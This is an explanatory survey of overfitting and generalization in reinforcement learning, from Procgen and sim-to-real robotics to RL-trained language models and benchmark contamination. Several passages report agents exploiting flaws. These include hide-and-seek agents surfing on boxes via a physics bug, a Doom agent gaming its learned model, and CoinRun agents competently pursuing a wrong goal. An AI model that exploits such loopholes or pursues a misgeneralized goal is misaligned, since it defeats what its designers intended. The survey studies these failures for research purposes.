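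In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested offline methods on new environments. They recorded a million transitions from trained PPO agents in 200 levels of each Procgen game, chose settings on 50 other levels, and tested on 100 more. Behavioural cloning, which ignores rewards and learns to copy the recorded actions, performed best across the 16 games on both training and new levels. It beat three offline reinforcement learning methods and two transformer-based methods. The transformer-based methods came close to it on training levels but fell behind on new ones. All the offline methods did worse than PPO trained by playing the games.

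Expert recordings might favor cloning, and *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) found that offline reinforcement learning can do significantly better than cloning when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. Mediratta and colleagues therefore mixed in recordings from an agent half as good as the expert, and cloning still did better on new levels. But when they trained and tested on a single level with such mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat cloning in most games, as in earlier research.

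The performance gap between training and new levels was similar for all methods on the mixed data, so cloning's advantage came mostly from learning the training levels better. Mediratta and colleagues say that existing methods typically underfit on such benchmarks.

Recording data from more levels, up to 100,000, considerably improved performance on new levels, while adding data without more variety did not. This supports counting levels, rather than transitions, as the training examples.

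More varied data doesn't always help. *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that adding recordings from other tasks significantly reduced the performance of all three offline methods it tested, by more than half on a humanoid robot. Extra levels of one game show the agent what stays the same from level to level, but recordings from other tasks mostly show actions that are wrong for the current task, which may be why they don't have the same benefit.

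### Pessimism and symmetry

Pessimism discourages actions that the data don't cover. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) argues that its effect on generalization depends less on the amount of pessimism than on its pattern. In the paper's test problem, a robot arm with two joints has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. The arm's shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, during training, but can be anywhere on it during testing. The best movement, relative to the arm, is always the same, so the agent only has to learn that the rotation is irrelevant.

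Pessimism is symmetric if it lowers the values equally in all four training positions. For infinitely wide networks, Weltevrede and colleagues prove that an agent with symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily pessimistic and still, with high probability, act optimally in new positions, provided the best action's training value exceeds the others' by a large enough margin. They also prove that in some problems, a value function with mild but asymmetric pessimism is certain to do worse than one with much stronger symmetric pessimism.

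The researchers checked this with ordinary networks, which they trained on values with built-in pessimism. The maximum return is 1.

| Largest underestimate | Symmetric: training | Symmetric: test | Asymmetric: training | Asymmetric: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

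The rows for 0.1 and 1 are the most informative, because all the agents were perfect in training and differed only in their test scores. In the last row, the asymmetric agent failed in training too, so its low test score is not just due to a failure to generalize.

In practice, if the recordings cover one shoulder position better than another, the agent will be more pessimistic about the second, even though the best movement is the same for both. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing the symmetry. They trained a standard offline algorithm, IQL, on recordings from a single position. With poor recordings, it scored 0.32 in the test. Adding copies of the observations rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised the score to 0.61. Instead penalizing the policy network for giving different outputs for an observation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.85. With expert recordings,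 both approaches worked well, scoring 0.94 and 0.98.

This method requires knowing the symmetry in advance, which is easy for a rotating arm but much harder for a Procgen game or a hospital. Weltevrede and colleagues tested it with two algorithms, but only on this one task.

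## When the simulator or the learned goal is wrong

A policy can do as well on new levels as on its training levels and still fail once it leaves the simulator. The simulator's physics may be wrong, or the policy may pursue a goal that matched the reward only in the levels it trained on. Training on more levels of the same kind prevents neither failure, although researchers often call both overfitting.

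### Exploiting a bug

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them, often by finding loopholes. In one case, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a playground simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo. The hiders learned to build forts and lock the ramps in place so that the seekers couldn't use them to get over the walls. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, jumped onto the box and "surfed" it to the fort. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders also found a bug. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

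The bug behind box surfing is present in every playground the simulator can generate, so a policy that exploits it should also do well in new simulated ones and would fail only in a real playground. Box surfing therefore doesn't fit the definition of overfitting as fitting accidental patterns in the training data. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and real environments, and "performance gap" for the difference between a policy's returns in them.

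The performance gap has two parts. Let $\nu$ be the distribution from which the simulator draws its environments, $\hat{J}_n(\pi)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ in $n$ training draws, $J_\nu(\pi)$ its expected return over all possible draws, and $J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ its expected return in reality. Then

$$\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) = \underbrace{\hat{J}_n(\pi) - J_\nu(\pi)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{J_\nu(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

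The error again splits into intrinsic and external parts, with reality as the test environment. Training on more levels reduces the intrinsic part, which comes from sampling, but not the external part, which doesn't depend on the number of levels $n$.

More training levels can even lead to a worse choice of policy. Suppose that a bug in a maze simulator lets the agent slip through a corner of the wall in nine mazes out of ten. A policy that relies on the corner earns 10 points where the bug works and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 9. An ordinary policy earns 8 in every maze. In real mazes, the corner policy earns 0 and the ordinary policy earns 8. The corner policy has the higher training average 74% of the time with ten training mazes and 99.8% of the time with 100. The extra mazes make the training averages better estimates of performance in the simulator, so the learner is more likely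 to select the policy that fails in reality. Testing on held-out simulated mazes would not reveal the problem, because the corner policy would average about 9 there too.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an optimizer will exploit a simulator's modelling errors. They describe this as overfitting and propose to measure it with the "simulation optimization bias". But their formula measures only the optimism that comes from selecting a policy on a finite sample of simulators, which shrinks as the sample size $n$ grows. If all the simulators share a bug, the bias can be close to zero even though the policy fails on the real robot.

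*Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes three sources of misspecification. In a dynamics gap, the simulated physics has wrong parameters or lacks a mechanism. In a distribution gap, training doesn't cover the starting states, objects or tasks that the robot meets. In an objective gap, the simulator's criterion for success doesn't match real success. For example, the simulator may count a part as inserted because it reached the right depth, even though it wouldn't hold in a real fixture. Better physics would not fix an objective gap, so engineers have to find out which gap they have before they change anything.

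### From simulation to a robot

*RoboSeek* (2025) reports success rates for four kitchen tasks, in simulation and on a real robot. The last column is for policies trained without domain randomization, which randomly varies simulator properties such as masses, friction or lighting during training.

| Task | Simulation | Robot | Robot, no domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 90% | 70% | 20% |
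| Pour milk | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Scoop cereal | 90% | 75% | 40% |
| Pour food | 80% | 60% | 20% |

With domain randomization, the average success rate fell from 89% in simulation to 74% on the robot. Without it, only about a third of attempts on the robot succeeded, so randomization clearly improved performance there. It is unclear how much randomization narrowed the gap between simulation and the robot, because that comparison also requires the simulated success rates of the policies trained without it.

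Domain randomization changes the training distribution $\nu$, whereas adding levels only draws more samples from it. If the simulator always sets the friction to 0.5, a million levels will not prepare a policy for a floor with a friction of 0.3. Muratore and colleagues tested domain randomization on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. Policies trained with one set of parameters, based on the manufacturer's values, solved both tasks in simulation. On the real machines, they failed in every trial with the pole and in all but two with the ball. Policies trained with randomized parameters succeeded in most cases.

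Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, explain why this can work without any real data. They model the simulator as a set of MDPs, one for each combination of physical parameters, and assume that the real world is one of them. Each episode uses one MDP drawn at random, and the agent isn't told which. An agent whose policy has memory can infer the MDP from its first moves and then act accordingly. Their "sim-to-real gap" is the regret in the real world, not the performance gap of Aljalbout and colleagues. If the set is finite and its members are different enough to tell apart, the regret over an episode of $H$ steps grows only like $\log^3 H$, so the loss per step becomes negligible in long episodes.

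This result also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other within a limited expected time. Otherwise, the regret can grow in proportion to $H$, as it might if the robot broke something while still finding out where it was.

The most important assumption here is that the set of simulators includes the real world. If it holds, randomization replaces a single misspecified simulator with a set that covers reality. If all the simulators share an error, the assumption is false and the theorem doesn't apply. For example, randomizing masses and friction would probably not have stopped the hide-and-seek agents from surfing on boxes, because they could still have pushed themselves along in mid-air.

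Too much randomization hurts performance. A policy that can't tell its training conditions apart has to compromise between them, like the robot arm that had to push without knowing the strength of gravity, and a wider range forces a larger compromise. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that the known bound for uniform randomization grows like $N^3 \log N$ with the number $N$ of candidate simulators. It provides statistical guarantees for an existing alternative, offline domain randomization, which fits the distribution to data recorded on the real system so that training concentrates on plausible values. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, report that excessive randomization makes robots overcautious, and that teams have largely switched to measuring the robot's actual parameters.

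*AffordSim* (2026) varied the range of object positions used to train a robot to put a banana on a plate. Its policies learned from simulated demonstrations, not from rewards. In every test, the object's position varied within a 10 cm window. The best policy succeeded in 10% of trials when its training positions didn't vary, 30% when they varied within 10 cm, 50% with 20 cm and 40% with 30 cm. Each setting had only ten trials, so the drop from 50% to 40% reflects one more failure, and the wider ranges also came with more demonstrations. The experiment is therefore better evidence that covering the test range helps than that going too far beyond it hurts.

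The choice of randomization distribution can affect success on the robot even when it hardly changes success in simulation. In a pick-and-place task in *DexSim2Real* (2026), plain domain randomization had a success rate of 93.2% in simulation and 71.5% on the robot. A version that adjusts the ranges automatically reached 94.1% and 78.2%. The paper's own method, which uses a large pretrained model to set the ranges and also gives the policy additional kinds of sensor data, reached 96.8% and 92.3%.

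Adding detail to a simulator can also make transfer worse. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) found that navigation policies transferred better from a less realistic simulator, which moved the robot directly instead of simulating its low-level motor control. Real and simulated controllers both have systematic errors, and a policy learns to compensate for the simulated ones. If the real errors are different, those learned corrections can hurt the policy's performance on the real robot.

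### Planning in a learned model

In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent estimates a model of its environment from data and plans in that model. This is an intermediate case, because the model's errors can come from chance. If an agent in the slippery maze has tried a move twice and slipped once, its model will give that move a failure rate of 1/2 instead of the true 1/10. A plan that relies on this error is overfitted in the ordinary sense, even though the planner exploits the error just as it would exploit one in a faulty simulator.

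*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with little data can do better by not planning too far ahead. The task sets a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the planner can use a smaller factor $\gamma$, which shortens its effective horizon to about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. This is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$ and two for $\gamma = 0.5$.

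A short horizon helps because it limits the number of policies the planner could choose. Suppose the rewards are known but the transition probabilities are not. Let $\Pi_\gamma$ be the set of policies that are optimal under at least one possible transition rule.

- With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts, so $\Pi_\gamma$ contains a single policy (unless there are ties).
- Raising $\gamma$ never removes a policy from the set. If a policy is optimal for an impatient planner, one can slow the world down by making the agent stay where it is with some probability at every step. In the slower world, a more patient planner ranks all policies in the same order as before.
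- With $\gamma$ close enough to 1, the set contains at least $|A|^{|S|-2}$ of the $|A|^{|S|}$ possible policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states (unless every state offers the same maximum reward).

The discount factor therefore plays the role that model size plays in classical supervised theory. With $n$ samples of every state-action pair and rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the value lost by planning in the estimated model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

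$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is the loss from planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used for evaluation, and it vanishes at $\gamma = \gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second term comes from errors in the model and uses the same union bound as before, here over the policies in $\Pi_\gamma$. It grows with $\gamma$ because $\Pi_\gamma$ contains more policies and errors add up over a longer horizon. More data shrinks only the second term, so the best $\gamma$ rises with $n$.

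The bound is too loose to be of much use as a numerical estimate. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and rewards of up to 1, no policy can lose more than 100 points, and the first term alone is 98 at $\gamma = 0.5$. The losses in the experiments were only a few points.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. For each MDP, they drew 1,000 datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short sequences of random moves, estimated a model from each dataset, and planned in it with discount factors $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.99. They then computed each policy's value in the true MDP. The loss was lowest at an intermediate $\gamma$. On average, the best $\gamma$ rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, although the true discount factor was 0.99. In a related test, the loss measured in the estimated model kept falling as $\gamma$ rose, while the loss in the true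 MDP fell and then rose again, which is the usual pattern of overfitting. Choosing $\gamma$ by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data as a check, came close to the best fixed $\gamma$ for every amount of data.

Horizons matter in neural network models too, though the main problem there is that prediction errors accumulate from step to step. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner with a learned model on four simulated control tasks. The best horizon for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. On three of the tasks, a 20-step horizon gave returns 9% to 86% lower than the planner's usual six-step horizon.

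More data fixes this kind of overfitting only if it covers the states the plan leads to. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game *Doom* entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually visits states unlike those in the model's training data, and that the model is wrong in those states. Recording more ordinary play might not add them.

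Checking a learned model on recorded data can miss this. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside many learned models of a four-legged robot, then tested the policies in a separate MuJoCo simulation. Every model that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that made the robot fall over or stand still. One of these models predicted the robot's next state in MuJoCo more accurately than the published model, which produced walking policies. Singh also fine-tuned 18 copies of the published model. All 18 were more accurate than the original at predicting both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. The study didn't test the policies on a real robot, but it shows that a model's accuracy over a few steps can be a poor guide to how well a policy that uses the model for a hundred steps will work.

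Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, therefore propose training the model against an opposing policy that searches for places where the model is wrong. In their continuous-control experiments, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter for choosing a policy.

### The coin and the end of the level

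An agent can also fail when the simulator and the reward are both correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded them only for getting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles and monsters but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

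They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in a new environment but acts as if it were maximizing a different reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. The difference matters because a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach states that an incompetent one would never reach. Goal misgeneralization also differs from box surfing, where the seekers achieved the goal the designers had set, but by means the designers hadn't intended.

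Success rates alone can hide the fact that an agent has learned the wrong goal. A follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels. The agent still got the moved coin 59% of the time, but a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it 56% of the time, because the coin is often on the agent's path.

An agent that runs right has learned a true and general rule about the training levels, "go to the end", rather than fitting noise. "Get the coin" earns exactly the same return on every one of those levels, so another million levels of the same kind would provide no evidence for one goal over the other. Which goal the network learns depends on which is easier for it to learn.

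Levels with the coin in a different place do provide evidence of the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. How much variety is needed depends on the task, however. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied its position within a region in the top right corner, and agents kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large.

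An agent's goal can be hard to identify. Langosco and colleagues let an agent walk through the wall at the end of a level. It kept moving right in all 114 episodes where it reached the wall, which suggests that it had learned "move right" rather than "go to the wall". But its value function gave the highest values just in front of the wall, so the policy and the value function had learned different wrong goals from the same training.

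To distinguish wrong goals from memorization, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some goal or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. They tested this in a small grid where the start and goal positions had never changed. The calculated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. It was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized the route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of all possible goals and quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

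### How far the word should stretch

Many researchers use "overfitting" for all these failures. Kirk and colleagues describe policies as overfitting to their training environments and treat the move from simulation to reality as one instance of the generalization problem. Morgenstein and colleagues go further and describe a whole way of training robots as "overfit to sim2real concerns". The broad usage emphasizes that in all these failures, a high training return doesn't carry over to the setting that matters.

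Using "overfitting" to cover simulator errors and wrong learned goals makes the remedy harder to see. If a robot falls because its simulator has the wrong friction, generating more levels or adding regularization may achieve nothing. The broad usage also makes a held-out set of simulated levels look like a sufficient test, but such a set can't reveal that a policy exploits a bug or pursues a wrong goal if doing so works in every level the simulator produces.

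In the narrow usage, "overfitting" refers only to sampling error. Langosco and colleagues come close to it when they class goal misgeneralization as an out-of-distribution failure. The narrow usage keeps the remedies for sampling error separate from those for distribution shift, but it can hide how small the training sample is. The designers of an environment make some choices only once, such as the physics engine or the rule for placing coins. Seen this way, 100,000 CoinRun levels are a single example of a coin-placing rule, and a policy that fails under another rule has overfitted to a sample of one. Whiteson and colleagues made a similar argument about learning methods tuned on a single benchmark.

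Researchers can sometimes enlarge that sample by testing a policy in a second physics engine. According to *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), MuJoCo treats contacts between objects as soft, while PhysX treats them as hard and corrects any overlap. A policy that works in one engine and fails in the other may well depend on how the first handles contact, and testing in both is much cheaper than breaking a robot. It also helps to name what a policy has fitted, because the remedy differs. If it has overfitted to 500 levels, researchers can add more levels, but if it has fitted MuJoCo's contact model, they need a different simulator.

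## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closer to supervised learning than any reinforcement learning in games or robotics, because the model trains on a fixed list of prompts with known answers. But the model has already been pretrained on a large part of the internet, possibly including the questions that researchers later use to test it.

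### One training step, and what it corresponds to

Most of the experiments in this area use GRPO, an algorithm that repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Let the model write several answers to each prompt, for example eight.
3. Have a program check each final answer, and give a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if not.
4. For each answer, subtract the group's average reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
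5. Make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, write the objective for a set of prompts $D$ as

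$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second, with weight $\beta$, penalizes the trained model for differing from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Training a language model by reinforcement learning is a contextual MDP in which prompts correspond to levels and answers to episodes. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. If researchers hold out some prompts from the same source, the difference between training and test accuracy is very close to the supervised generalization gap, and the PAC-Bayes bounds of Zhu and colleagues limit this difference. Researchers can also corrupt the labels by replacing the reference answers with wrong ones. The main remaining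 difference from supervised learning is that the model learns from its own answers and receives only a signal of whether each one was right.

Training differs more from supervised learning when the model acts over many turns, for example by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the agent gets an instruction, then alternates between writing an action and reading the environment's response, and receives its reward at the end. An early mistake affects everything the agent reads afterwards, just as a self-driving car that leaves the road changes what it sees next.

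Evaluations can also hold out either tasks or whole environments. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, distinguish new tasks in a familiar environment, such as another shopping request on the same website, from new environments, which may have different commands, observations and goals. They note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalizes comes from new tasks only. The term "environment scaling" blurs this distinction. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), researchers use it for collecting more episodes in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building worlds with new rules.

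### Training on a single prompt

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already trained on a lot of mathematics, on a single problem. Procgen agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to generalize, which would suggest that training on one prompt is useless. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight answers to each copy.

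Reinforcement learning on a single geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%, so the other 1,208 added almost nothing to these scores.

Another of their problems is to find the speed of the wind on a sail, given its pressure. Training accuracy on each of the two problems levelled off near 100% within 100 steps, but test accuracy kept rising. Training on the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the geometry problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model did eventually overfit, and after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million answers, its solutions to the sail problem became a mixture of correct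 calculation and multilingual gibberish. Its solutions to test problems remained readable, and it still got 74% of MATH500 right.

The model visibly overfitted its only training prompt but did not get worse on new ones. This is hard to explain if it learned its mathematics from that prompt. The prompt was a problem about a sail and contained no number theory, yet accuracy on number theory rose from 24% to 79%. The base model could already nearly solve the problem. In 128 attempts, 58% of its answers were 12.7, which is more accurate than the reference answer of 12.8.

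Wang and colleagues then either changed the reference answer or removed the reward and kept only an entropy bonus, which encourages the model to spread its probability over more tokens. The table gives the results for the sail problem.

| Training signal | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0 |
| Reference answer 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Reference answer 12.7 | 73.4 |
| Reference answer 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes guesses it) | 57.0 |
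| Reference answer 929725 (wrong, and the model never guesses it) | 64.4 |
| No reward, entropy bonus only | 63.4 |

With a reference answer of 4, the model learned to give this wrong answer to its training problem, and still improved by 21 points on the test. About 27 of the 39 points gained with the right answer were available without any reward. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the improvement, both with one problem and with 1,209, to format. The base model sometimes repeats a meaningless word until it runs out of space and never states a final answer, and almost any training cures this. (They also report the best checkpoint for each benchmark, which makes all the trained models look slightly better than they are.)

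The remaining 11 or so points seem to depend on a sensible reward, but they could still come from abilities the base model had. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the dispute over whether RLVR adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Sceptics give the base model as many attempts as the trained one and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 99.9% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, so training that raises 10% to 80% makes almost no difference on this measure. In several studies, the advantage of RLVR shrank or vanished under such a comparison. But the paper also cites longer training runs, with periodic resets, that reached solutions the base model did not find by repeated sampling.

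Release seems the better description of most of the gain from one-prompt training. The gain is still generalization, because practice on one problem improved performance on others. But the number of prompts does not measure how much information the model had to learn from, whereas the number of levels roughly does for an agent that starts from a random network. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), a single problem designed to combine several disciplines improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology more than larger datasets did, which fits this reading. Gains also depend on the model. The six-benchmark average for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had less to release, rose only from 17.5% to 19.0% with the sail problem and to 19.8% with all 1,209 problems.

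### Does supervised fine-tuning memorize?

The usual alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using a model with 11 billion parameters that can read images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed instructions through real streets. It used compass directions such as "north" in training, and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the rules.

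Both methods started from the same model, which had already received some SFT to stabilize its answer format. The table shows performance under the changed rules, measured by success rate for the card game and per-step accuracy for navigation.

| Task | Before (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
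| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The contrast is large, but "memorizes" may be the wrong word for what these tests show. Chu and colleagues define memorization as producing "near-exact copies of training examples", whereas the tests measure what happens when a rule changes. A model that always counts a king as 10 has learned something true of every training example, like the CoinRun agent that runs to the end of the level. The stated rule never varied during training, so the model could ignore it without losing accuracy.

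*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. When Lin, Sang and colleagues varied the instructions during SFT, the models followed new instructions well. Adding worked reasoning steps to the examples helped with harder problems, and doing both matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' examples had no long reasoning steps. It also argues that many such comparisons measure whether a model keeps old abilities, not whether it gains new ones. The third row of the table is a clear case, because the model could already navigate with "left" and "right" before SFT destroyed the ability.

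Other results favour reinforcement learning. In *MEM1* (2025), an agent trained by reinforcement learning on two-question tasks got about 1.6 questions right on six-question tasks. Its SFT counterpart got 0.09 right, even though it had also trained on tasks with one and three questions.

The most informative challenge to the claim that reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) concerns the amount of data. Hou and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT did about as well in mathematics but worse elsewhere, though it used one correct answer per prompt while reinforcement learning used eight answers. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced,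 about 39,000, it nearly matched reinforcement learning. It fully matched it when they also included the wrong answers, for a total of about 138,000. They attribute this to rare solution methods, which they say appear more often in the larger sets and are useful outside mathematics.

The best SFT model generalized better than the one trained by reinforcement learning, but nine tenths of the SFT model's training data came from a model that reinforcement learning had improved, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT makes reinforcement learning unnecessary. It suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the varied answers it generates during training, and less from the update rule. It also shows that the number of prompts can be a misleading measure of training data, since two methods with the same prompts had very different amounts of data to learn from.

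### Test questions the model had already read

In 2025, several groups reported that Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the models had already seen the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500 and asked it to complete the rest.

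| Test set and model | Rest of the question reproduced exactly (%) | Correct answer despite the missing text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| MATH-500, Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| LiveMathBench, Llama3.1-8B | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The version of LiveMathBench in this test came out after the Qwen2.5 models. A model can't complete half of a benchmark's questions word for word without having seen them, so the MATH-500 questions must have been in the pretraining data, often with their solutions.

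For a clean comparison, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator of random arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems and held back 300, separately for problems with five and ten steps. Exact matches were too rare to learn from, so the reward for answer $a$ when the correct value is $b$ was

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

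where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave unstable training and no reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. On MATH-500, by contrast, random rewards had raised the same model's accuracy considerably.

A model can learn something even from random rewards, and Wu and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO limits the change in a token's probability in one update, typically to 20% either way. Inside this range, the random pushes up and down cancel out. Outside it, the limit leaves only a push back towards the range. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets pushed back if it rises above 0.6 or falls below 0.4. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 to be pushed down, which is impossible, so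 on balance it can only gain. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already favours, which for a memorized question is the memorized answer.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's skill at mathematics, explains the gains from spurious rewards. The contamination is beyond doubt, but comparing MATH-500 with random arithmetic doesn't fully isolate its effect, because the two differ in more than novelty. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from RLVR training the Qwen base models to handle a chat template they had never trained with, which had made their starting scores much lower.

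Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorized answers inside the network. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with wrong rewards, it gave the correct MATH-500 answers increasing probability, but its predictions of the full text, including the question, got worse. Llama got worse at both. They then restored parts of the Qwen network to their original state and tested it on questions it had answered incorrectly before this training and correctly afterwards. Restoring part of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on these questions from 98% to 86%. The original model reached 78% on them in this test, so the restored part accounted for 12 of the 20 points gained. The same operation had no effect on LiveMathBench.

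The 12-point drop may not be due to memorization alone, because Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked. Performance on such questions is likely to get worse when part of the network returns to its earlier state, whether or not memory is involved. The control on LiveMathBench is therefore more important than the size of the drop. In a later test, they weakened the suspected neurons only when a detector flagged a prompt as leaked. It flagged 79 of 128 improved MATH-500 questions and none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. They found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen2.5 model and limit their claim to that model family.

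This kind of memorization defeats the usual split between training and test data. The answers got into the model before reinforcement learning began, so it makes no difference whether the RLVR prompts overlap with the test. Suppose the model has memorized a share $c$ of all the questions in a source and solves the others with probability $p$. Its accuracy is then

$$c + (1-c)\,p$$

on the training prompts and on the held-out prompts alike. With $c = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, both scores are 75% and the gap is zero, although the model would solve only half of any truly new questions. A random split of the prompts measures what RLVR has memorized. To exclude what pretraining has memorized, the test questions have to be newer than the pretraining data or come from a generator.

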